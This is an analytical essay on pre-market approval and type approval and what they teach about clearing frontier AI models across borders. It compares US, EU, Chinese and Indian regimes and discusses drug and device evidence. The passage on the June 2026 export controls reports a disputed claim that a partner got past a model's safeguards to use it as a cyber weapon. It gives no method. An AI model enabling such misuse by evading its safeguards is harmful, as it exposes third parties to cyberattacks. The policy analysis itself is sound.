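# Pre-market approval for AI models across borders: what type-approval systems teach

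## What pre-market approval and type approval are

Pre-market approval means that a product may not go on sale until an authority has examined evidence about it and approved it. Type approval is the form suited to mass production. The authority examines a representative sample and approves the design, and the approval then covers every unit the maker builds to that design. Authorities approve cars and airliners this way. Several governments now also check frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, before developers release them. But each approval comes from one state and covers one design, while developers usually offer the same AI model in many countries at once and change it often. Whether national approval can work for such a product depends a good deal on what approval involves and on how much one state can rely on work another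 has already done.

### Four ways to control entry to a market

Approval by an authority is the strictest of the usual controls, because the product stays off the market until the authority decides. States also use third-party conformity assessment, self-certification and notification, all of which require the authority to do less before the product is sold.

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows that a product meets set requirements. Cernat (2022), in *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?*, sorts these procedures by who carries them out. In third-party assessment, an independent body, private or public, tests and certifies the product. Regulators tend to require this for riskier goods. EU law calls an organisation that a member state has designated to do this work a "notified body". The state decides which bodies are competent and leaves them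 to assess individual products.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority checks only afterwards. Trade lawyers call this a supplier's declaration of conformity. Because a declaration alone gives a regulator little evidence, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) lists safeguards that may be needed: inspections of goods already on sale, product liability, proof that the maker's own test facilities are competent, and penalties high enough to deter false declarations. Companies like self-certification mainly because it gets goods to market sooner. In the EU, a buyer cannot tell from the CE mark alone which procedure the maker followed. For many goods, the maker affixes the mark on its own declaration, with a technical file that authorities can demand.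 For some riskier goods, a notified body must certify the product first.

Notification is lighter still. The company tells the authority what it is doing and need not wait for an answer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe such a duty under the EU's AI Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training, which can be before training begins. The notice gives the estimated amount of computation and the method behind the estimate. The developer may argue that its model, though large, is not among the most advanced, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. This decision determines which duties apply to the developer, not whether it may release the model. The Commission enforces those duties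 afterwards, with fines if necessary.

The AI Act is stricter about AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, and their providers must complete a conformity assessment before sale. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) studied the original proposal and wanted stronger safeguards where providers assess themselves through internal checks. The requirements for one large group of high-risk systems, those in the Act's Annex III, will start only on 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

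A useful way to tell the four apart is to ask whether a company can sell its product if the authority does nothing. It can if it only had to notify the authority or declare conformity, but not if it needs approval.

### A type approval, step by step

The European Union's vehicle regulation (2024) sets out the full type-approval process for vehicles such as new passenger cars.

The carmaker applies to the approval authority of only one member state. The carmaker must declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the same type, so a maker that fails in one country cannot simply try the next. The application includes a folder of drawings, data and photographs. The authority may also demand access to the car's software and algorithms, and enough documentation to understand how the maker developed them.

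Next, a technical service, which is a laboratory that the authority has designated, tests cars representative of the type. Where the rules allow a range of test conditions, the laboratory may pick any value in that range, which makes it harder to tune a car to one known setting. Simulation can replace some physical tests if the maker asks and the authority agrees.

The authority then checks the results against the requirements and confirms that the factory has arrangements to keep its output consistent with the sample. If the authority finds that a car meets every requirement but still presents a serious risk to safety, it must refuse approval and send its evidence to the other member states and the Commission. Legislators therefore allowed authorities to judge that the rules had missed something, even in a field with decades of detailed technical rules.

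If the authority is satisfied, it issues a type-approval certificate, whose number shows which state granted it and which requirements the type met. The maker can then issue a certificate of conformity for each car it builds. With narrow exceptions, other member states must let those cars onto their markets.

After granting approval, the authority takes samples at the factory to check whether the cars still match the approved type. It does this at least once every three years, unless a specific rule sets another interval. The maker must report any change in the particulars on file, and the authority decides how to classify it. If no test needs repeating, the change may be a revision, and the authority only updates the papers. Other changes require an extension, for example because they call for further tests, and the authority issues an updated certificate. If a change goes beyond what an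 extension can cover, the maker has to apply for a new approval.

An approval lapses when the type cannot meet new mandatory requirements, or when the maker has built no car of that type for two years. It becomes invalid if it rested on false declarations or falsified test results. If new cars no longer match the approved type, the authority must either ensure that the maker corrects production or withdraw the approval.

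### How a foreign approval can count at home

Suppose a factory in country A wants to sell an electric kettle in country B. Both countries require an empty kettle to switch itself off, within sixty seconds in A and within thirty in B. How much B accepts of the work already done in A determines what B's authority still has to decide.

The weakest form of cooperation between approval authorities is sharing information. Suppose country A's authority tells country B's that it has found sticking switches in one maker's kettles. B's officials now know where to look, but they still test the kettle themselves, under their own rules, and make their own decision about whether to approve it.

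With regulatory reliance, B's officials read A's assessment and give it significant weight, but B still makes its own decision. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), uses the World Health Organization's definition, under which the relying authority "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for its decisions. For the kettle, B might accept A's findings on insulation and heat, and ask for one extra test at thirty seconds before deciding. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority does roughly this for medical devices. It shortens its review of a device that a recognised foreign authority has approved, provided that the intended use is essentially the same, and it can still ask for more data or refuse. Brazil's regulator has a similar route but requires the device to be essentially identical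 to the one approved abroad.

Accepting foreign test reports limits B's discretion a little more. B has agreed to accept measurements made by laboratories in A, such as the finding that the kettle switches off after twenty-five seconds, but someone in B still compares the figure with B's limit and issues B's certificate. Correia de Brito and colleagues describe such a scheme for electrical goods, in which certification bodies from 57 participating members accept one another's reports.

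One step further, B accepts the foreign certificate itself. This is usually done through a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), a treaty by which states accept each other's test results or certificates, usually without making their rules the same. A laboratory in A tests the kettle against B's thirty-second rule and certifies it, and the kettle enters B without another test. B recognises the laboratory's competence. A kettle that is lawful in A must still meet B's rule, though the name "mutual recognition" leads many people to think otherwise. As Correia de Brito and colleagues stress, B gives up none of its safety objectives and alters none of its procedures. It still writes the rule, has a say in which foreign laboratories qualify, and can act against dangerous kettles in its shops.

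The strongest form of recognition is accepting foreign rules as equivalent. B admits the kettle that takes fifty seconds because it has concluded that A's rules, taken as a whole, protect people about as well as its own. B can decide this product by product, through an equivalence agreement, and remain free to refuse the next one. Or two countries can make recognition the general rule and allow only exceptions that are listed or hard to obtain. Of the cases Correia de Brito and colleagues surveyed, only the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand made recognition the general rule, and both rest on unusually deep economic and political ties.

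If A and B both adopt the thirty-second limit, a certificate from A also shows compliance with B's rule, so B gives up much less by accepting it than it would if their rules differed. EU member states accept each other's car approvals on the basis of common rules, as do parties to a 1958 United Nations agreement on vehicles.

Regulators and researchers use these terms less consistently than this ladder suggests. IMDRF counts accepting a foreign decision as one type of reliance, while others treat the two as separate. Cernat classes the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand as an MRA with fully aligned legislation, but Correia de Brito and colleagues treat it as a leading example of countries recognising rules that differ from their own. A state that agrees to "recognition" may also keep more power than the word implies. Australia recognises approvals from a list of foreign device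 regulators, but every device must still meet Australian requirements, and the Australian regulator audits some applications. What the importing state can still refuse is therefore a safer guide to an agreement than its title.

### Models, versions and systems

It is harder to say what the product is with AI than with a kettle. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and the architecture that arranges them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A chatbot is therefore a system. The European Commission considers AI agents to be typically systems too, because they will usually have some form of interface.

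Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents alongside the academic literature and found that definitions of AI models and systems are ambiguous and inconsistent, especially about the boundary between the two. Two of their cases show why that boundary matters for approval. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may well have remained embedded in the underlying model. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model, because components they had added had drawn the material out. An approval authority could miss the problem in the Italian case if it examined only systems, and the problem in the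 Chinese case if it examined only models.

A version is a model in one particular state, with its own set of parameters, and the developer replaces it whenever it trains the model further. The European Commission treats everything the same developer does after the start of the large initial training run, before or after release, as belonging to the same model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. This definition of a model works reasonably well for continuous duties, such as the duty to keep assessing risks. It would be very lenient as the basis for approval, because a certificate for a model would also cover later versions that no authority had tested. For most of a car type's life, regulators worry that the factory's output will drift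 from a fixed, approved design. AI models differ because the developer changes the design itself, while all copies of a given version have identical parameters.

Models also cross borders in ways that physical goods do not. Under the AI Act, a model reaches the EU market when a developer first makes it available there, whether by remote access, by download, through a cloud service or inside an application. The Commission's examples, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, also include a copy that the provider places on a customer's own infrastructure. The route matters a great deal to an authority that wants to examine or stop a model.

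With remote access, the parameters stay on servers abroad and users send requests through a programming interface. The developer can replace one version with another in every country overnight, and can also cut off a single country if ordered to. A national authority has nothing it can seize or test without the developer's help. With a local cloud, a copy runs in a data centre inside the country or on a customer's machines, so the authority can at least reach an operator. Downloadable weights (the parameters, published as files) are the hardest case for any approval that an authority might later withdraw, because anyone can copy and alter them and the developer cannot recall them.

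Car law relies on the importer, who must check for a valid certificate before selling. A user who reaches a model over the internet often deals directly with the foreign developer, so there is no importer to do the checking. The EU tries to address this by applying its rules to developers wherever they are and by requiring those outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they place a model on the market.

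### Three views and five points of dispute

Views on approving frontier AI models fall roughly into three camps. The first wants each state, or a bloc such as the EU, to approve models before their release on its territory, because the state must answer to its people for any harm. The second wants no advance approval. Developers would decide when to release, with duties to disclose, notify and pay for damage, and authorities would intervene afterwards. The third wants one competent authority to examine each model and all other states to recognise the result. The three camps disagree on five points.

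1. Testability. An approval is worth something only if the authority can say what it approved and what the tests established. Supporters of approval, national or shared, need this to be possible for a general-purpose model; many opponents doubt it.
2. Acceptance of foreign decisions. Approving once works only if states will let another state's yes, and perhaps its no, stand in for their own.
3. Regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to seek approval, or where to release, so as to face the weakest requirements. It threatens national approval if a model that one country blocks is a download away in the next, and it threatens shared approval if developers can pick the authority.
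4. Capacity. Someone has to employ people who can examine a frontier model and get them access to it, and it is unclear how many states could.
5. Updates. If every new version needs a fresh decision, approval may never catch up with the product; if none does, the certificate soon describes a model that nobody uses any more.

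## How governments clear AI models before release today

Of the United States, the European Union, China and India, only China has a standing rule that makes developers of general-purpose AI services wait for an authority's clearance before opening them to the public. The American government calls its review voluntary, but in June 2026 it forced two models off the market worldwide and asked for a third to be held back. The EU places duties on developers of such models but does not require permission before release. India asked developers to get permission in March 2024 but dropped the demand two weeks later.

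### Testing by agreement in the United States

The oldest American arrangement relies on agreements with individual companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Its staff test the models' capabilities and safeguards and report the results to the developer. They cannot delay a release, and no statute requires developers to sign an agreement. Developers also have no decision to appeal, because CAISI does not approve or reject models.

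### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, and the Trump administration began work on a more formal process. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first task was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted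 partners", organisations that receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the planned release to trusted partners, although press accounts usually describe them as coming before public release. The order does not set a length for the trusted-partner stage, so the wait before a general release could be much longer than a month.

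The order also has no equivalent of a type-approval certificate. The benchmark determines which models the framework covers, but the order sets no pass mark, provides for no decision at the end of the 30 days and states no consequence if the testers find something alarming. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under another, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that disputes the NSA's designation therefore has no appeal under the order, though it can decline to take part. If the government does not respond, the developer can legally release the model.

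The no-licensing clause, however, limits only the authority officials may derive from that one section. A separate clause preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export controls of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for records of the administration's AI policy. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

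The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, confidentially and immediately, that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter does not require the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. The bureau had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this case as the first time the government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

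The only public evidence is two conflicting accounts, both of which Rozenshtein reports. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Anthropic refused. Anthropic says that a tester found a narrow way around the safeguards and used it to find a few minor software vulnerabilities. It says the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government had published no standard that outsiders could use to judge which side was right.

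The legal basis is uncertain as well. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it is at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. One of the provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered every foreign national. It is also unclear whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply has received an export. The user never sees the parameters or the source code, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the existing rules do not treat potential access to a technology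 as a release of it. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap too, since it had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

Export-control decisions are difficult to appeal because Congress has exempted most of them from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded its powers. A third party, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, but Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the weakness in dispute, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

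One government acted alone under an export law, and users in every country lost both models for more than two weeks. When a developer serves a model from its own computers, the state with power over the developer can stop the model everywhere, whatever other states have decided about it. A foreign authority that had examined and approved Fable 5 could not have kept it available.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

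On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to a small group of trusted partners and shared the list with the government. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes the company as saying that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". No agency issued a public order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI therefore held back a product it was legally free to sell for twelve days, and launched it widely only once officials agreed. If they had not agreed, OpenAI would have had no formal decision to contest.

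Officials finished the framework called for in the June order by 1 August, the order's deadline. On 4 August they briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies on it, but declined to publish it. Outsiders have learned about it from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Nolan (2026) collects much of this information in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

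By these accounts, the framework covers models that are closed (the developer does not publish the parameters), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. Developers should submit a model when it is as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment where the operators log all access, and the company's own employees face limits on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review together, so it is hard to name one authority that decides. Semafor reported that the process was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way.

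The framework reportedly exempts models with downloadable weights. These include releases from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which worry Washington more than most. Some American companies that publish weights fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's endorsement. The day after the briefing, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) suggested that the exemption might not last.

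The framework's text was still secret in early November. Protect Democracy had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The best evidence of how the scheme runs is the government's own index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government derived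 those names from confidential customer lists it had received.

The 28 records run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing customers more than a month before the framework existed, and they continued afterwards. The government cited an unsigned draft of an executive order as the legal authority for the scheme, but also withheld that draft. Its reasons for secrecy have changed. In August a White House official, speaking to Axios, treated the framework as unclassified material that the administration preferred not to publicize. In October the government withheld the framework under exemptions including the one for classified national-security information.

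Foreign governments have as little information as the American public. Protect Democracy notes that the White House will not disclose whether any foreign government is among the trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, a foreign authority that wants to test a covered American model before release might have to wait until the American review is over.

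### Voluntary scheme or licensing system

The administration describes all this as voluntary collaboration, and the order's text and history support that description. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the earlier draft, and that he told reporters he didn't want anything to get in the way of the country's lead in AI. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary label and called the order a step in the right direction.

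Critics from quite different political camps call the result licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a de facto licensing regime behind closed doors, one more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The Center for American Progress, on the centre-left, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, and that the action against Anthropic serves as an implicit threat to every other developer. (Conner wrote that article too, so it and *The Many Open Questions* are not independent voices.)

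American law does not require a licence to release a frontier model, and the order expressly avoids creating such a requirement. But critics have the better argument that developers need the government's approval in practice. If Sacks's account is right, the one developer known to have refused a request lost its two best models within days, and OpenAI, asked two weeks later, complied. Other companies could conclude that they should comply too, even though no rule requires it. Still, two cases from one summer are weak evidence about a scheme whose terms came later, and the government reportedly had no plans to use export controls against other models of similar ability.

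American clearance of AI models is unusual even as a form of licensing. A carmaker knows in advance which tests its car must pass and receives a certificate that other authorities can read, whereas American AI developers receive a go-ahead, sometimes by email, based on a classified benchmark and the judgement of several offices. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the country has no trusted, standardised process for evaluating AI risks and falls back on blunt tools. Another state that wanted to rely on American clearance would have no published test, finding or certificate to consult.

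### The European Union: assessed systems, supervised models

The EU's rules, by contrast, are public, detailed and largely not yet in force. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI by use. It bans a few practices, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most alone. General-purpose models have a separate chapter.

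An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is through products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The notified body that examines the product also checks the AI requirements as part of the same procedure.

The other route is through the list of uses in Annex III, which includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing and border control. For nearly all of these, the provider self-certifies after internal checks. The exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance by their faces, whose providers may self-certify only if they have applied official technical standards in full. If those standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them, a notified body must examine the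 system. If a police, immigration or asylum authority will use the system, a public supervisory authority examines it instead, which is the closest the Act comes to state approval.

The EU AI Act requires a procedure for providers to appeal against notified bodies' decisions. Certificates expire after at most five years, or four for the uses in Annex III, and the Act sets out which modifications require a new assessment. Bodies outside the EU could also carry out assessments under the Act if their country concludes an agreement with the EU.

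General-purpose models need no such assessment, partly because assessors under EU product law check a product against its intended purpose. A model that can draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions has no single purpose. The Commission's first proposal, from 2021, contained no rules for such models. When legislators added some in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding obligations. The compromise was a set of continuous duties. All developers must document their models and have a policy on copyright. Those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the parameters from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission.

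The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a pre-release check. A developer that has signed its safety chapter must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model. The office does not have to respond before the release. After the release, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

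The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems but not those for models. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, though developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and the amendments of 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU can therefore enforce duties for models, which need no approval, but the assessments that could keep a system off the market have not yet begun.

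### China: filing that works like approval

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service is open to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Measures do not cover research or internal company use.

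In China, the provider first assesses its service, or hires someone to do so, against the criteria in a technical document of February 2024. The authorities later turned this document into a national standard. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from content that undermines state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of these acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. The provider then submits its report, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the internet regulator of its province, which reviews them and can also test the service. The provincial regulator passes the file to the national regulator, the Cyberspace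 Administration of China, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services it has accepted.

By 31 March 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration had listed 346 services, up from 302 three months earlier. Apps that only call a model already on the list go through a simpler registration with the local office.

This is formally a filing, which Chinese administrative law distinguishes from a licence. Yet a service covered by the Measures cannot lawfully open to the public until the regulator has accepted its file, so a provider that gets no answer cannot launch. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank and so not a neutral source, argues that registration in China turned into licensing and gave the government a veto over what AI products may say. It seems right about the rule's effect. The Measures contain no appeal procedure of their own, so a rejected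 provider has to rely on general administrative review and the courts. The Cyberspace Administration can have others take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

The American benchmark measures whether a model can attack computer systems, while the Chinese tests mostly concern what content it will produce. A pass in one country would give the other government little of the information it wants, even if the two governments trusted each other.

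### India: a permission rule that lasted two weeks

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to online platforms. Anyone who wanted to offer Indian users an AI model that was unreliable or still being tested needed the government's explicit permission and had to label the model as possibly unreliable. Platforms had fifteen days to report what they had done to comply. The advisory came shortly after an answer from Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi angered the government.

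The ministry did not say which office would grant the permission, what evidence an applicant should bring or how long a decision would take. The demand's legal force was also doubtful, because the ministry relied on platforms' existing duties under its 2021 internet rules, which contain no power to license AI models. After entrepreneurs protested, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the responsible minister of state, said the demand was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labels but no longer required the permission or the report.

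### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who decides | Evidence | Legal force | Appeal | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI agreements | The developer | Government tests before and after release | Voluntary agreement | None needed | Release is lawful |
| US: Order 14409 and the August framework | NSA director designates models; several offices review them | Classified cyber benchmark; up to 30 days' access | Voluntary in law; in June 2026 OpenAI waited for a go-ahead | None under the order | Release is lawful, but the developer risks a reaction |
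| US: export-control letter, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Disputed report of a weakness in the safeguards | Binding; legal basis contested | Narrow grounds in court | No access for foreign nationals |
| EU: high-risk systems | Provider, or a notified body for regulated products and some biometric systems | Technical file, quality system, sometimes tests | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Against notified bodies' decisions | Self-assessed systems can be sold; others wait for a certificate |
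| EU: general-purpose models | The developer; the Commission supervises | Documentation, evaluations, risk reports | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | EU courts | Release is lawful |
| China: public generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration, after provincial review | Self-assessment and test questions, mostly on content | Binding; a filing in name, approval in effect | General administrative review and courts | No public launch |
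| India: advisory of 1 March 2024 | "The government", no office named | Not specified | Doubtful; replaced after two weeks | Not specified | No launch of untested models, on the ministry's reading |

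## The case for national approval of AI models

A developer that decides when to release its own model keeps the revenue but pays for only part of any damage the model causes. If the model makes a cyberattack possible, the victims may never have been the developer's customers, and their losses could exceed the company's total assets. Supporters of national approval conclude that the state whose people would be harmed should decide when the model can be released. Economists and political scientists, writing mostly about drugs, have explained why a state's veto might also change how firms behave before they apply for approval.

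### Why a veto makes firms test more

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as the power to require a firm to test its product before some further step, such as release, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the firm may take that step. They model it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices in the United States. A state can have just one of these powers, as when it can require tests but not block a launch, or can keep firms out of a trade without testing anything. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers reinforce each other, because a firm that needs test results to reach the market has to run the tests the way the regulator wants.

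The claim that required approval makes firms test more comes from formal models, including those in Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) and Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019). The regulator probably wants stronger evidence of safety than the firm does, so the firm keeps testing after it would otherwise have launched. Most of the cost of approval therefore comes from experiments done before the decision, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but the argument depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator sees every experiment. A firm that could run ten tests in private and submit only the best three might win approval for a product that had failed the other seven.

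Approval also gives firms a long-term reason to behave well. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator improves its chances of approval and shortens the wait. Frontier AI developers are probably in a similar position, since customers move to newer models quickly and each developer will soon need approval for a successor. But the incentive is weak for a firm with one model and no plans for another. It also rewards firms that only seem careful, unless the regulator can identify them.

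### When a state should approve

A simple rule shows how strict the authority should be. Let p be the probability that a model causes serious harm if released, B the benefit of release if the model is safe, and L the loss if it is not. The expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pL. If refusal is worth zero, the state should approve when this is positive, which means when

p < B / (B + L).

Two hypothetical countries, X and Y, would each gain B = 1 from a safe model. X would lose 9 from a dangerous one, so its threshold is 10 per cent. Y would lose 99, so its threshold is 1 per cent. Both read the same test report and agree that p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 5 per cent. Release is then worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 to X and 0.95 − 4.95 = −4.00 to Y. X approves the model and Y refuses it, and each decision is correct given what that country would lose.

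Y might have more to lose because its hospitals and power grid run on old software that a model with hacking skills could break into. Or the model might work poorly in Y's main language and so bring smaller benefits. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so halving the benefit has the same effect as doubling the loss.

This is the best argument for making the decision nationally. X and Y disagree because they have different things at stake, and more testing cannot remove that disagreement unless it moves p below 1 per cent or above 10. If they disagreed only about p, they could pool their evidence and perhaps settle the matter. A single authority deciding for both would have to choose one threshold, and for any p between 1 and 10 per cent its decision would be wrong for one of them.

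The same rule explains why a developer left to itself would test too little. Suppose the developer gains 1 from a launch and loses only 4 in a disaster, because no court can make it pay more than it owns. Its threshold is then 20 per cent, so if everyone initially puts p at 15 per cent, it launches at once. Now suppose a test exists that safe models always pass and dangerous models pass half the time. Each pass halves the odds that the model is dangerous. One pass lowers p to about 8 per cent, which is enough for X. Y needs five passes, because p is still just above 1 per cent after four. Without the two vetoes, the developer would have run none of these tests.

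The example assumes that the tests are independent. If L were a million times B, the state would need p below about one in a million, and eighteen passes in a row would still be enough. Hardly anyone would trust such a result for a real AI model, because a flaw that escapes one test may well escape the next for the same reason. The rule is of little use to an authority that cannot estimate p, and whether tests of AI models can support numbers like these is a separate question.

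The rule also leaves out two things that matter for AI. First, it treats refusal as final, but an authority can reverse a refusal later, whereas nobody can recall published parameters. This is a reason to refuse a model slightly below the threshold if a further test might change the answer. Second, each country counts only its own losses. If someone in X uses the approved model to attack hospitals in Y, X did not consider Y's loss when it approved the model, and Y's own refusal did not prevent it. The case for national approval is therefore stronger for harms that stay where people use the model, such as bad medical advice, than for harms that cross borders.

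### Evidence from medical devices

Approval of AI models is too new to show whether stricter checks lead to safer products. The best comparison comes from medical devices, because for years the United States and the EU applied checks of different strictness to many of the same products. In the United States, makers of the riskiest devices generally had to show the FDA that the devices were safe and effective. In the EU, a notified body, which the maker chose and paid, checked that a device was safe and performed as intended, but the maker did not have to prove that patients got better.

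*Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016), a cohort study in the BMJ, followed 309 new heart, bone and joint, and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. The researchers searched American and European databases for later safety alerts and recalls. They found at least one for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27 per cent) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 per cent). After adjusting for the type of device, the size of the company and other differences, they found a hazard ratio of 2.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.2. This means that at any given time after approval, a device approved first in the EU was about three times as likely to have a safety problem that led to an alert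 or recall.

The study cannot show that the stricter review caused the difference. Makers chose where to apply first and may have taken their less mature devices to Europe because approval was easier there. A supporter of strict approval could answer that this, too, is an effect of the easier route. The confidence interval is wide, partly because only 11 American-first devices had a problem. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, since they depend on how hard authorities look for problems. Nor do they account for the patients who gained from getting a device earlier. The EU adopted stricter device rules in 2017, so the comparison describes a system that has since been replaced.

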